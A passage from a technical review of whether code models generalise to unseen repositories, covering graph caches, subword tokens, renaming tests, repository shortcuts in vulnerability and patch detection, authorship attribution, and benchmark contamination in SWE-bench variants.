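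The graph-structured cache instead gives each word in the input a node of its own. Suppose a Java version of `ledger` has a method `addTax`, a variable `taxRate` and another variable whose name the researchers have hidden. The system processes the code as follows:

1. It parses the code into a syntax tree. The leaves are mostly tokens, and the other nodes are constructs such as loops and method calls.
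2. It adds edges for the flow of data and control, like those in the C# network.
3. It splits all the visible names into words and adds a cache node for each different word. In this example, the cache nodes are `add`, `tax` and `rate`.
4. It connects each cache node to everything whose name contains the word, so `tax` has edges to both `addTax` and `taxRate`.
5. It gives every node a starting vector (a list of numbers). For names and cache nodes, a small network computes part of this vector from the letters, so even a word that never occurred in training has a vector of its own.
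6. It passes information along the edges for eight rounds. In each round, node v with vector h_v collects the sum m_v = Σ M(h_v, h_w, e_vw) over its neighbours w, where e_vw is the type of edge. Its new vector is U(h_v, m_v). Training determines the functions M and U.
7. It produces an answer. To fill in a blank, it picks the node with the highest score, and the answer is correct if that node is a use of the right variable. To name a variable, it writes one word at a time.

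Each word of a name can come from the cache or from a fixed list:

P(word) = g·P_cache(word) + (1 − g)·P_list(word)

This is the same kind of mixture as in the n-gram cache, except that the network calculates the weight g for each word instead of using a constant.

The table gives the accuracies in percent. All of these networks used the data-flow edges, and a name counted as correct only if every word matched.

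| How the network handles words | Blanks, seen | Blanks, unseen | Naming, seen | Naming, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed vocabulary | 80 | 59 | 19 | 4 |
| Vectors computed from letters, no cache | 90 | 84 | 20 | 6 |
| Cache nodes without edges to names | – | – | 26 | 8 |
| Full graph-structured cache | 97 | 92 | 53 | 41 |

On the fill-in-the-blank task, the gap between seen and unseen repositories shrank from 21 points to 6 when the network could use the letters of unfamiliar words, and to 5 with the full graph-structured cache. Most of the closed-vocabulary network's gap on this task therefore came from how it handled words. But even with the cache, the error rate rose from 3% on seen repositories to 8% on unseen ones, a larger proportional increase than the closed-vocabulary network's rise from 20% to 41%.

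In naming, the closed-vocabulary network lost 79% of its score on unseen repositories, and the full cache lost 23%. Their losses in points are similar (15 and 12) only because the closed-vocabulary network scored much lower on seen repositories.

Words missing from its vocabulary can't fully explain the closed-vocabulary network's 4%. About 72% of the names in the test data contained only words on its list, so it could have written far more of them than it did. The version with unconnected cache nodes could also write any word in the input, including words not on the list, but it named only 8% of variables correctly in unseen repositories. Adding edges from the words to the places where the code uses them raised this to 41%.

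The full cache therefore lets the network use names without remembering them. The words come from the test code, and training only teaches the network how to choose among them. If `taxRate` and the hidden variable appear in the same calculation, the edges connect the word `tax` to that calculation, even if the network has never trained on `ledger`.

Data-flow edges mattered much more for filling in blanks than for naming. Without them, the accuracy of the full-cache network on unseen repositories fell from 92% to 80% for blanks, but only from 41% to 38% for names.

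Cvitkovic and colleagues tuned the training settings on the closed-vocabulary network, so the comparison did not favour the cache. The cache networks ran about 30% slower. With only three unseen repositories, the exact size of each gap is uncertain, but the ranking of the networks is more reliable because they were all evaluated on the same tests.

### Subword tokens

Most later models instead build names out of pieces. *Big Code != Big Vocabulary* measures the problem of missing words in 13,362 Java projects. The training data contained 11.6 million different words, but more than 40% of those in the test projects were missing from it. With a more practical list of the 75,000 most common words, almost 80% were missing. Splitting names at capitals and underscores reduced these figures to 8% and 20%.

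Byte-pair encoding reduced them to zero. The method starts with a list of single characters and repeats two steps:

1. Count how often each pair of neighbouring units occurs in the training text.
2. Join the most common pair into a new unit and add it to the list.

It might first join `t` and `a` into `ta`, and later `ta` and `x` into `tax`. After a set number of joins, such as 10,000, common words are single units and rare ones are made of several. A new name goes through the same joins in the same order. The misspelled name `inculdedtemplate`, for example, became `in`, `cul`, `ded` and `template`. Since the single characters stay on the list, a model can spell any name.

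A model that can spell a name may still fail to predict it where it belongs. *Big Code != Big Vocabulary* compares a network that uses these units with one that has a closed vocabulary. It uses the same 107 training projects and 38 test projects as Hellendoorn and Devanbu. As in their experiment, the networks predicted the test code first with fixed weights and then while learning from it. The researchers scored the predictions by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 100 points when the correct token is the first suggestion, 50 when it is the second, 33 when it is the third, and so on.

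| Network | No training on the test project | Training on the test project along the way |
|---|---|---|
| Closed vocabulary | 62.3 | 71.0 |
| Subword units | 63.8 | 77.0 |

Subword units, which let the networks spell every name, added only 1.5 points on entirely new projects, but 6 points once the networks could also learn from the project. The difference was larger for identifiers alone. When the networks kept training on the project as they went, their first suggestion was correct for 45.5% of identifiers with subword units and 31.0% with a closed vocabulary.

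More training data from other projects reduced the benefit of learning from the test project but did not eliminate it. The largest subword network, trained on nearly 90 times as much code, needed 2.40 bits per token on unseen projects. When it also trained on each project during testing, it needed 1.23 bits, so the correct token became about 2.3 times as probable. The researchers restored the original weights after every project, so this gain came from code in the same project. Subword units removed one cause of the gap by letting the model produce names it previously could not, but the model still had to learn how a repository uses its names.

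### Renaming tests

Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models*, tested how much small edits to a Java method affect models that propose a name for it. They trained Code2Vec, Code2Seq and a graph network on three datasets, then edited the test methods without changing their behavior. In one example, Code2Vec correctly proposed `compareTo` for a method, but proposed `getCount` after the researchers renamed the method's parameter from `other` to `var0`.

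The table shows how often four kinds of edit changed the proposed name, in percent, averaged over the datasets:

| Edit | Code2Vec | Code2Seq | Graph network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename one variable | 44.9 | 48.5 | 33.4 |
| Swap two independent statements | 65.4 | 43.3 | 29.0 |
| Exchange a `for` loop and a `while` loop | 52.3 | 44.0 | 33.2 |
| Add an unused variable | 33.8 | 39.2 | 38.5 |

These figures overstate how much the models depend on variable names. Swapping two statements leaves every name in place, yet it changed Code2Vec's answer even more often than renaming a variable did, so much of the instability does not come from names.

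Most of the changed answers were also wrong before the renaming. On the largest dataset, renaming a variable changed 42.1% of Code2Vec's answers, but 37.4% of all its answers went from one wrong name to another. Renaming made about 17% of Code2Vec's originally correct answers wrong, compared with 24% for Code2Seq and 5% for the graph network. The graph network receives explicit information about data flow, which may be why its correct answers were more stable.

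Renaming more variables changed more of the answers from two of the models. In methods with at least four variables from the largest dataset, renaming a quarter of the variables changed 45.6% of Code2Vec's answers, and renaming three quarters changed 57.0%. Code2Seq's figure rose from 43.2% to 58.8%, while the graph network's hardly changed.

All the test methods came from projects absent from the training data, so the models couldn't have been recalling names from those projects. They must have learned to rely on names such as `other` from the way programmers write Java elsewhere. A renaming test on unseen projects measures this general reliance. To detect memory of a repository, researchers would also have to rename code from seen repositories and check whether scores fall further there than on unseen ones.

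Shen and colleagues also distinguished missing names from misleading ones. They tested models that search a collection of functions for the one that matches a description, again scoring them by mean reciprocal rank. CodeBERT scored 93.1 with the original names, 72.8 with placeholders and 37.1 with names taken from an unrelated function. GraphCodeBERT, which has the same architecture but also uses data flow, scored 94.0, 79.8 and 45.8. Data-flow information made the drops smaller, but misleading names could still influence the results more than the code itself. Shen and colleagues caution that some test functions may have been in the models' training data, which could affect both the original scores and the drops.

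*When Names Disappear* (2025) cites earlier research that also found substantial drops after simple renaming and proposed a method, Cream, for separating helpful information in names from misleading information.

Names matter much less when the answer is already in the code. Shen and colleagues asked three general language models from 2024 for the types of 317 Python variables, chosen because nearby code made their types clear, for example by assigning a number. Replacing the variable's name with a placeholder or a misleading name changed accuracy by at most 3.2 points. A drop after renaming is therefore partly due to the task, since any method would do worse on some tasks without names.

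### Names and structure in each task

In *Empirical Study of Transformers for Source Code*, Chirkova and Troshin (2020) ran the kind of ablation that was missing for the C# network and tested on unseen repositories. They split Python and JavaScript files by the GitHub account that owned them and removed duplicates. They then trained a Transformer on each of three tasks, with and without the names that programmers had chosen. To remove the names, they replaced each one with a placeholder such as `var1`, using the same placeholder each time the name recurred. In another version, they kept the names but removed all information about order and structure, so the Transformer received each program as an unordered collection of parts.

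The results for Python were:

| Task and measure | Complete input | Placeholders for names | No order or structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and repairing a misused variable, accuracy | 81.6 | 81.7 | 26.8 |
| Naming a function, F1 | 35.7 | 25.3 | 34.8 |
| Completing code, mean reciprocal rank | 54.6 | 58.8 | 53.1 |

For choosing variables, structure is clearly more important. Placeholders made no difference in Python and improved accuracy in JavaScript from 75.6% to 78.5%. These results, and the small effect of removing labels from the C# network, mean that a model can do the task well without remembering names, in both seen and unseen repositories. Names can still help. When Chirkova and Troshin averaged the predictions of a Python network with names and one without, accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 82.8% for two networks with names. Names can also cause a gap between seen and unseen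 repositories in a model that handles new words badly, as in the closed-vocabulary network of Cvitkovic and colleagues.

Models that predict names rely mainly on other names in the code. Chirkova and Troshin's network lost 10 points without those names but less than one point without order or structure, so it mostly guessed a function's name from the words and constructs in its body. This strategy can work in any repository if the body contains ordinary words. To name a variable with a term the team invented, the model needs either earlier training on the repository or a mechanism, such as the graph-structured cache, that can take the term from the surrounding code.

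The results for completion are harder to interpret, because replacing names with placeholders changes what the network has to predict. For example, one Python file contained the misspelled variable `argmnents`. The network given placeholders correctly predicted that the same placeholder would appear again. The network given real names could not produce the word, because its fixed vocabulary lacked about a quarter of the names and values in the data. In JavaScript, placeholders lowered the score from 64.2 to 60.8. The subword experiments are better evidence for this task, since their networks had to produce the real names. They suggest that the networks use general patterns to complete much of the code and knowledge of the particular project to complete many of its identifiers.

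Code summarisation also relies heavily on names, especially the function's own. When Shen and colleagues replaced a single name in each function, the average ROUGE-L score was 16.8 for function names, 18.5 for parameters and 19.0 for local variables. The function's name often contains much of the summary, so a model that receives `add_tax` can write "adds tax" without using the rest of the code, even in a repository it has never seen.

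## What do classifiers learn when the label goes with the repository?

A classifier learns to recognise the repository if that helps it predict the label. If most of the functions labelled vulnerable in a dataset come from a few repositories, any name or coding habit that identifies those repositories also predicts the label. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut, because it predicts the label in that dataset but has nothing to do with the task. A shortcut raises a model's score on seen repositories but doesn't help on unseen ones.

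### A classifier that ignores the logic

For example, a dataset might have 100 functions from repository A, of which 60 are vulnerable, and 100 from repository B, of which 5 are vulnerable. A classifier flags every function from A and none from B. It finds 60 of the 65 vulnerable functions and raises 40 false alarms. Its scores are:

- precision, the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable: 60 / 100 = 0.60
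- recall, the share of vulnerable functions that it flags: 60 / 65 = 0.92
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 · 0.60 · 0.92 / (0.60 + 0.92) = 0.73

Flagging every function in both repositories would give an F1 of only 0.49. In general, if a share p of the functions is vulnerable, flagging every function gives an F1 of 2p / (1 + p). It's hard to interpret an F1 score without knowing p, since this baseline is 0.67 when half the functions are vulnerable and 0.10 when one in 20 is.

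A random split puts functions from A and B in both the training and test sets, so the shortcut works on the test set too. It fails on a third repository, C, where the classifier flags every function if the code looks more like A's and none if it looks more like B's. Scoring each repository separately would also reveal the problem, because the classifier gives every function in A the same answer and so cannot separate the vulnerable ones from the safe ones.

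Real datasets can differ almost as much as A and B. *DiverseVul* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2023) combined five existing collections of C and C++ functions with a new one. In Devign, the collection from FFmpeg and QEMU, 46% of the functions are labelled vulnerable, compared with 4.5% in Big-Vul, which covers 348 projects. A model trained on the combined data could therefore improve its score by recognising code from FFmpeg and QEMU.

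### Recognising security fixes

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection* (Loose, Bienhüls and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem using commits instead of functions. The models had to decide whether a commit fixes a vulnerability. A reliable tool for this would help users install fixes sooner, because public warnings appear a median of 25 days after the fix and some fixes never get one.

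The researchers merged 20 datasets totalling about 183,000 commits and trained 270 models with 125 million to 80 billion parameters. Their main comparison of splits uses 88,687 commits from 1,341 C and C++ projects, and 32% of the commits are labelled as fixes. Three quarters of the commits come from 35 projects, and the share of fixes varies considerably between projects, so a model could raise its score a lot by recognising the project.

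They compared a random split, a time-based split and a repository-level split that kept related repositories together and balanced the share of fixes. The table shows results for models that received only the changed code and the surrounding lines, without comments or the commit message. "Missed" is the share of fixes that a model misses when its threshold allows false alarms on at most 0.5% of the other commits.

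| Model | F1, random | F1, time-based | F1, unseen repositories | Missed, random | Missed, unseen repositories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency baseline | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 90% | 98% |
| CodeBERT | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 85% | 99% |
| CodeT5-Large | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 86% | 97% |

F1 was 16% to 24% lower on unseen repositories. With comments left in the code, the drop reached 28% for CodeT5-Large, although that model's score on unseen repositories varied a lot between runs. CodeBERT and CodeT5-Large had no C or C++ code in their pre-training data, so the unseen repositories were absent from both pre-training and fine-tuning.

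The baseline is a statistical model that uses only word frequencies, with more weight on words that are rare in other commits. It ignores word order, so it cannot capture what the code does. Yet on the random split it scored within 0.02 of the two neural networks. Much of what the networks gained from seen repositories was therefore available from vocabulary alone.

Flagging every commit would give an F1 of about 0.49. The baseline scored slightly below this on unseen repositories, and the neural networks were only 0.04 to 0.05 above it. The results are even worse at the strict threshold, where CodeBERT found 15% of the fixes on the random split but only about 1% on unseen repositories.

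Loose and colleagues also plotted CodeBERT's embeddings, the lists of numbers with which it represents each commit, on a two-dimensional map. Commits from the same repository formed clusters, and still did after the model was fine-tuned only to identify fixes. The model therefore kept information about the repository, but the map doesn't prove that it used this information to choose a label. The drop on unseen repositories is better evidence of that.

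#### The additional drop on time-based splits

Scores were even lower on the time-based split, which could mean that security fixes have changed over the years. To check, Loose and colleagues sorted the commits by date, trained a new CodeBERT model on each of several overlapping periods, and tested each model on the commits that followed its period. F1 fell from 0.62 for the earliest period to 0.29 for the latest.

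The mix of projects had changed as well. The original datasets covered different repositories over different years, so later test sets contained more commits from projects missing from the training data. They also contained fewer fixes, which lowers F1 even if a model is equally good at recognising them. The researchers therefore attribute most of the additional drop to these changes in the dataset's composition. A time-based split of merged data can unintentionally become a partial repository-level split.

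#### Larger models

Larger models did better on unseen repositories, but not well enough for practical use. One comparison covers the 77% to 85% of commits that RepoSPD, a competing system, could process. In it, Qwen3-Coder-Next (80 billion parameters) had an F1 of 0.59 on unseen repositories. The baseline scored 0.51, UniXcoder (125 million parameters) 0.49, and RepoSPD, which adds information from elsewhere in the repository to UniXcoder, 0.53.

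Loose and colleagues report results on both splits for PatchDB, one of the 20 datasets. On unseen repositories, F1 fell from 0.58 to 0.53 for the baseline, from 0.65 to 0.62 for UniXcoder, and from 0.69 to 0.67 for Qwen3-Coder-Next. Qwen3-Coder-Next, the largest model, had the smallest drop in F1, but the share of fixes it missed under the strict threshold rose from 86% to 95%. The gap in F1 can therefore be small even when the gap at the threshold a user would choose is large.

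For the larger models, "unseen" means only that a repository was not in the fine-tuning data, since their pre-training data very likely included many of these repositories. Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial model tested without fine-tuning, repeatedly gave the correct vulnerability or commit identifier when shown a code change. It had no web access, so the identifiers must have come from its training data.

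#### Wrong labels and commit messages

Wrong labels also affect these scores. Security experts checked a sample of 200 commits and found that more than 90% of the labels were correct for ordinary commits and for fixes listed in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Among the other supposed fixes, only 29% corrected a flaw that an attacker could plausibly exploit. The researchers also examined fixes that Qwen3-Coder-Next had missed in the main dataset, and most were mislabelled.

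The same kinds of label errors occur in seen and unseen repositories, so they lower both scores. They could still widen the gap between them if some repositories have more errors than others, because a model trained on those repositories can learn which of their commits tend to be mislabeled.

In the subset whose fixes are all listed in CVE, about 92% of labels are correct. With these more accurate labels, Qwen3-Coder-Next's F1 on unseen repositories rose to 0.68, but the model still missed 82% of fixes under the strict threshold.

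Commit messages provide another shortcut. CodeBERT scored 0.86 on the random split from the message alone and 0.64 from the code alone. The fixes in some of the original datasets were collected by searching messages for certain keywords, so a model can score well by learning those keywords. On unseen repositories the message-only score fell to 0.77, which suggests that part of the advantage came from how particular projects write their messages.

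### Vulnerability detectors on unseen projects

Vulnerability detectors also do worse on unseen projects, but the reported drop in F1 varies from 0.02 to about 0.40. Some comparisons change only whether the model has seen the project, while others also change the labels, the number of duplicates or the share of vulnerable functions.

*An Empirical Study of Deep Learning Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2022) compares models' scores on seen and unseen projects while changing little else. In each of five rounds, the researchers took a dataset of 310 projects and set aside all the functions from randomly chosen projects, at least 10,000 functions in total. They trained the models on about 158,000 functions from the remaining projects and tested them on the unseen projects and on 10,000 other functions from the seen ones. F1 was lower on unseen projects for every model, by 0.11 on average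 and by 0.32 at most.

*Dataflow Analysis-Inspired Deep Learning for Efficient Vulnerability Detection* (2022) makes a similar comparison on Big-Vul. The paper introduces DeepDFA, a network modelled on the analysis compilers use to track values through a program.

| Model | F1, seen projects | F1, unseen projects | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineVul | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| UniXcoder | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
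| DeepDFA | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| DeepDFA and UniXcoder combined | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.12 |

DeepDFA's score dropped very little on unseen projects, as would be expected if it relied on how values move through code and not on a project's vocabulary. But it still scored lower on those projects than the language models did, so the tool with the smallest drop isn't necessarily the best one for a new project.

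The high scores on unseen projects are not good evidence that these models find vulnerabilities. Big-Vul labels a function as vulnerable if a security fix changed it, but such fixes often change other functions too. Chen and colleagues checked a small sample of Big-Vul's "vulnerable" labels and found that only 25% were correct. If that figure holds for the whole dataset, a perfect detector would flag only a quarter of the functions labelled vulnerable, and its F1 could not exceed 0.40. A model that scores 0.77 must also be flagging many functions that were mislabelled as vulnerable. It has probably learned which functions tend to change in a security fix, a pattern that carries over to new projects.

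#### When vulnerable functions are rarer

Chen and colleagues report the largest drop. They set aside 95 random projects and trained models on the rest. CodeT5 Small, a model with 60 million parameters, had an F1 of 0.49 on seen projects and 0.09 on unseen ones.

Part of this drop comes from the test set rather than the model. Vulnerable functions make up about 3.6% of the unseen test set, compared with 7.9% of the full dataset, and false alarms lower precision more when vulnerable functions are rarer. On a random split of the full dataset, CodeT5 Small had an F1 of 0.45, flagging 42% of the vulnerable functions and 3.9% of the safe ones. With the same two rates, its F1 on the unseen test set would have been about 0.35. The rarity of vulnerable functions explains about 0.10 of the difference, leaving about 0.25 unexplained.

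The shares of vulnerable and safe functions that a model flags don't depend on how common each kind is. On unseen projects, CodeT5 Small flagged 7% of the vulnerable functions and 1.8% of the safe ones. It flagged functions less readily than on the random split and was also less accurate. When the researchers gave vulnerable functions more weight in training, it flagged 17% of the vulnerable functions and 3.2% of the safe ones. That false-alarm rate is close to the one on the random split, but the model found less than half the share of vulnerabilities it found there.

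Chen and colleagues also tried sampling training functions equally often from every project, but this lowered F1 on unseen projects for all three models they tested. Equal sampling stops large projects from dominating training but doesn't change the share of vulnerable functions within each project, so a model can still use the project to predict the label.

Adding the new collection to the training data helped most models on unseen projects. CodeBERT's F1 rose from 0.06 to 0.12. The collection added both functions and projects, so we can't tell which caused the improvement. *An Empirical Study of Deep Learning Models for Vulnerability Detection* compares training on 76,000 functions from Chrome with training on 76,000 from about 51 projects. Five of the six models had a higher median score when trained only on Chrome. Training on a variety of projects therefore doesn't guarantee that a model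 will avoid project-specific features.

#### Synthetic code, copies and new labels

*Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) tested four earlier detectors on real code. Their F1 was on average 73% lower than in the original papers, and still 54% lower after retraining on real code.

These averages don't measure the effect of unseen projects. Some of the detectors had trained on artificial examples written to illustrate known flaws, and up to 68% of the samples in their original datasets were duplicates after preprocessing. The retrained detectors had seen the test projects, so their 54% drop must have other causes.

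One of the comparisons is closer to a test on unseen projects. The researchers trained their own version of the Devign detector on FFmpeg and QEMU and tested it on Chromium and Debian code. Its F1 was 0.17, the same score as flagging every function would get. After training on other functions from Chromium and Debian, it scored 0.30.

The training sets also differ in their share of vulnerable functions, 45% for FFmpeg and QEMU and 9% for Chromium and Debian, but this cannot explain the whole difference. The reported scores imply that the detector from FFmpeg and QEMU flagged 37% of vulnerable functions and about 31% of safe ones, so it could barely tell them apart. The retrained detector flagged 27% of vulnerable functions and about 5% of safe ones.

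*Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features* reports an equally poor result for simple models in a cross-project test. With a random split, a model using only code measurements ranked functions by how suspicious they were, and the top 10% contained 15.6% of the vulnerable functions. In the cross-project test, the top 10% contained 10.5%, compared with the 10% expected from choosing functions at random.

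*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports an even larger drop. The 7-billion-parameter model StarCoder2 had an F1 of 0.68 on Big-Vul and 0.03 on the paper's new dataset, PrimeVul. This drop isn't a gap between seen and unseen repositories, because PrimeVul is split by date and the same repository can be in both the training and test sets. PrimeVul also has more accurate labels and no exact copies, and only 2.7% of its test functions are vulnerable. After training on PrimeVul itself, StarCoder2 scored 0.18. The remaining 0.50 difference from its Big-Vul score therefore reflects some combination of the more accurate labels, the removal of copies, the rarity of vulnerable functions and the split by date.

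PrimeVul also includes a test in which recognising the repository doesn't help. Ding and colleagues paired vulnerable functions with their repaired versions, keeping only pairs that shared at least 80% of their text. Both versions come from the same repository and use almost the same names, so a model has to detect what the repair changed to tell them apart. StarCoder2 labelled both versions correctly in 2.3% of the pairs and labelled both safe in 88.3%. GPT-4, a much larger model from 2023, did no better than guessing.

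#### Results that vary by project

The drop is sometimes small. *LineVD* (2022) describes a model that identifies vulnerable lines instead of whole functions. When each of ten large projects was left out of training in turn, the model scored only slightly lower on that project than on random splits. This held even for Chromium, which supplies 30% of the vulnerable samples. This may be because all the lines of a function come from the same repository, so recognising the repository cannot help the model find the vulnerable line.

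The older field of defect prediction has the same problem. Its models estimate which parts of a program are likely to contain bugs, often from simple measurements of the code. A new project has no record of past bugs to learn from, so its developers have to borrow a model from other projects, where the same measurements may relate differently to bugs. *Explaining the Contributing Factors for Vulnerability Detection in Machine Learning* (2024) reports a related experiment on vulnerabilities in 15 Android projects, in which each project was tested with a model trained on the other 14. Precision and recall both exceeded 80% for only five projects, even though all 15 were from the same domain.

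### Authorship attribution

In authorship attribution, a model identifies which of several known programmers wrote a piece of code. The author label can match the repository exactly. If one programmer wrote all of `ledger` and another wrote all of `chess`, a model can identify the author of `invoice.py` from the word `tax`, without learning anything about either programmer's style.

Many authorship attribution datasets have that flaw. In *Authorship Attribution of Source Code*, Bogomolov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2021) tested two models on 40 Java projects, each by a different programmer. When files from every project were in both the training and test sets, a neural network identified the author 97.9% of the time and a simpler statistical model 98.5%.

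They then used a single large project with many developers, the programming editor IntelliJ IDEA. For each developer, they put the methods from some folders in the training set and those from other folders in the test set. The two sets could come from neighbouring folders deep in the project in the easiest version, but came from different top-level folders in the hardest. The methods and developers were the same each time, and the sizes of the training sets differed by less than 3%.

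As the training and test code came from folders further apart, the neural network's accuracy fell from 48% to 22%, and the simpler model's from 42.2% to 19.6%. More than half of the neural network's correct answers in the easiest version therefore depended on training and testing on nearby code. Nearby code shares names, internal functions and subject matter, which Bogomolov and colleagues call the developer's work context.

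The larger fall, from 98% to 22%, has several causes. The IntelliJ IDEA test used single methods instead of whole files, and its developers shared conventions and worked on each other's code. The 22% is still well above the 5% or so that guessing would achieve if 21 developers had written equal amounts. Personal style may explain some of that difference, but a developer who works on similar features in different folders would also leave clues in the vocabulary.

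Bogomolov and colleagues sorted each developer's methods by date, divided them into ten equal parts, then trained a classifier on one part and tested it on another. Accuracy fell as the gap between the two parts grew, and for the most distant parts it was less than a third of what it was for the closest. The developers' habits may have changed over the years, but the project had also changed, and this test cannot separate the two effects.

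## Do language models do worse on new or private repositories?

Language models usually score lower on private or recent coding tasks than on older public ones. In tests from 2026 that ran the same model with the same agent software on both kinds of task, the gaps ranged from about 5 to 30 percentage points. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from the code being unfamiliar, because the private and recent tasks may also be harder.

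A repository-level split of the fine-tuning data cannot settle the question, because most public repositories were probably already in the model's pre-training data.

### Exposure in pre-training and fine-tuning

Holden and Kahani (2024), in *Code Linting Using Language Models*, measured the two kinds of exposure separately. They fine-tuned CodeBERT to act as a linter, a tool that flags likely mistakes such as unclosed files. To get labels, they ran two existing linters on 6,477 Java projects. In one task, the model predicted whether a method had any issue, which was true of half the methods. In the other, it had to identify exactly which types of issue a method had.

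About half of the projects came from CodeSearchNet, which was also in CodeBERT's pre-training data, and the rest came from a GitHub search. Holden and Kahani held out randomly chosen projects of both kinds and fine-tuned the model on most of the remaining data. They then tested it on the held-out projects and on other methods from the fine-tuning projects. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Project in pre-training data? | Any issue, project in fine-tuning | Any issue, project held out | Issue types, project in fine-tuning | Issue types, project held out |
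|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 83.1 | 86.6 | 82.8 | 83.8 |
| No | 79.8 | 79.1 | 75.0 | 72.2 |

Fine-tuning on a project made little difference, and in the first row scores were higher on the held-out projects. This is probably because linters apply the same rules to every project, so their labels depend less on a project's habits than names or comments do. Accuracy was 3.3 to 11.6 points higher on projects from the pre-training data. If exposure caused this gap, a test that splits only the fine-tuning data would miss most of it.

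However, the two groups of projects may also differ in age, size or purpose, because the GitHub search returned only projects tagged with the name of a build tool, Maven. CodeSearchNet projects also supplied about 87% of the methods in the full dataset, so most of the fine-tuning data was code like theirs. The reported scores imply that close to half of the methods in each of the four groups had issues, so the share of methods with issues does not explain the difference in scores.

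Chance differences in project difficulty also matter. In the first task, the model scored 3.5 points higher on held-out CodeSearchNet projects than on those used for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a project is unlikely to make a model worse at it, so the held-out projects were probably easier. The pre-training advantage of 3.3 points is no larger than that difference, so it could also be due to easier projects. The advantages of 7.5 and 11.6 points on held-out projects are harder to explain this way. Researchers could test whether exposure is the cause by repeating the experiment with a version of CodeBERT pre-trained without CodeSearchNet code. If that model still scored higher on the same projects, exposure would not be the reason.

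For a current large model, almost every public repository belongs in the first row of the table. Holding a repository out of fine-tuning changes only its column.

### Substitutes for a held-out repository

Researchers now look for code that cannot be, or probably isn't, in a model's pre-training data. Most of their tests follow SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 issues from 12 popular Python repositories. A coding agent receives the whole codebase and a description of a bug or missing feature. It has to change the code so that the tests for the issue pass and the repository's other tests still pass.

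In September 2026, the best model scored 97% on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of 500 tasks, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard. OpenAI had already stopped using the subset because of contamination, as it explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

The substitutes differ in what they keep out of the training data:

| Test material | Could the model have trained on the fix? | Could it have trained on the repository? |
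|---|---|---|
| Recent issue in an older public repository | No | Yes |
| Newly written task in an older public repository | No, until someone publishes the solution | Yes |
| Repository with a restrictive licence | Possibly | Possibly |
| Private company repository | No, unless the code has leaked | No, apart from copied public code |
| Repository created after the training cutoff | No | No, apart from copied public code |

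### Recent issues

*SWE-rebench* (2025) describes a benchmark built automatically from GitHub issues and the pull requests (proposed code changes) that resolved them. The original collection has more than 21,000 Python tasks. The leaderboard uses smaller monthly sets, which totaled 860 tasks by June 2026, according to Andriushchenko (2026). Every model runs in the same simple agent with the same prompts.

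In its *SWE-rebench* announcement, Nebius, the cloud company behind the benchmark, explains that it tracks contamination by model release date. This rule is cautious because a model's training data must be older than its release.

AI-Radar reported *SWE-rebench* results for 48 tasks in January 2026 and 57 tasks in February. The table compares these scores with the model developers' own figures for SWE-bench Verified, as listed by Morph, a company that sells access to coding models. All figures are percentages of tasks solved.

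| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, January | SWE-rebench, February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8 | 51.7 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium effort on SWE-rebench) | 80.0 | 51.0 | 64.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 80.2 | 39.6 | 54.6 |

All three models scored lower on the recent issues, but their scores also rose by 13 to 15 points between January and February, when both the tasks and the test setup changed. AI Productivity reports that the February update removed an 80-step limit and worked demonstrations. These changes raised Claude Opus 4.6's score by 13.6 points, almost as much as the 15.5-point gap between its February and Verified scores. With only 57 tasks, a score can also have a standard error of up to 6 points from the choice of tasks alone.

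Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 were 0.6 points apart on SWE-bench Verified, but 12.1 points apart on the January tasks and 10.7 on the February tasks. Training on the older issues, or on many tasks like them, may have raised MiniMax's Verified score more than Claude's. But each developer ran its own Verified tests, and a benchmark on which both models score 80% may be too easy to show a difference in ability. The SWE-rebench researchers concluded in 2025 that contamination might have inflated some models' Verified scores.

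Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, avoided the problem of different agents by running both tests themselves. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 17.3% of 110 SWE-rebench tasks that were newer than the model. The 29.5-point gap can't come from the agent software, but it could come from the newer tasks being harder.

*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) introduces a similar benchmark, SWE-bench-Live. The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) lists it as having 1,319 tasks from 93 repositories. An agent called RepoLaunch sets up each repository and runs the tests to check each issue and its fix. Models scored lower than on older, fixed benchmarks, and their scores were especially low on large codebases and on fixes that span several files. Such tasks would be harder in a familiar repository too, so these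 results don't isolate the effect of unfamiliarity.

### New issues in old repositories

A date filter keeps a bug's fix out of the training data, but not the rest of the repository. If someone reports a bug in Django this month, a model released last month cannot have trained on the fix, but it may have trained on years of Django's code. It could then name the classes involved and pick which file to open first without searching the code.

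Recent-issue benchmarks therefore resemble the time-segmented tests of Nie and colleagues, where removing recent code from training reduced a small model's performance far less than removing the whole project did. Nobody knows whether the same is true of large models fixing bugs. If it is, a test on recent issues misses most of the advantage a model gets from having seen the repository.

*DeepSWE*, a 2026 benchmark, also uses new tasks in existing repositories, but its tasks don't come from real issues. According to *SWE-at-Scale* (2026), it has 113 tasks in 91 open-source repositories, and its creators wrote the solutions themselves and did not merge them into those repositories. One task, described in *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, is to let programmers choose a step size when slicing a list in the ABS programming language.

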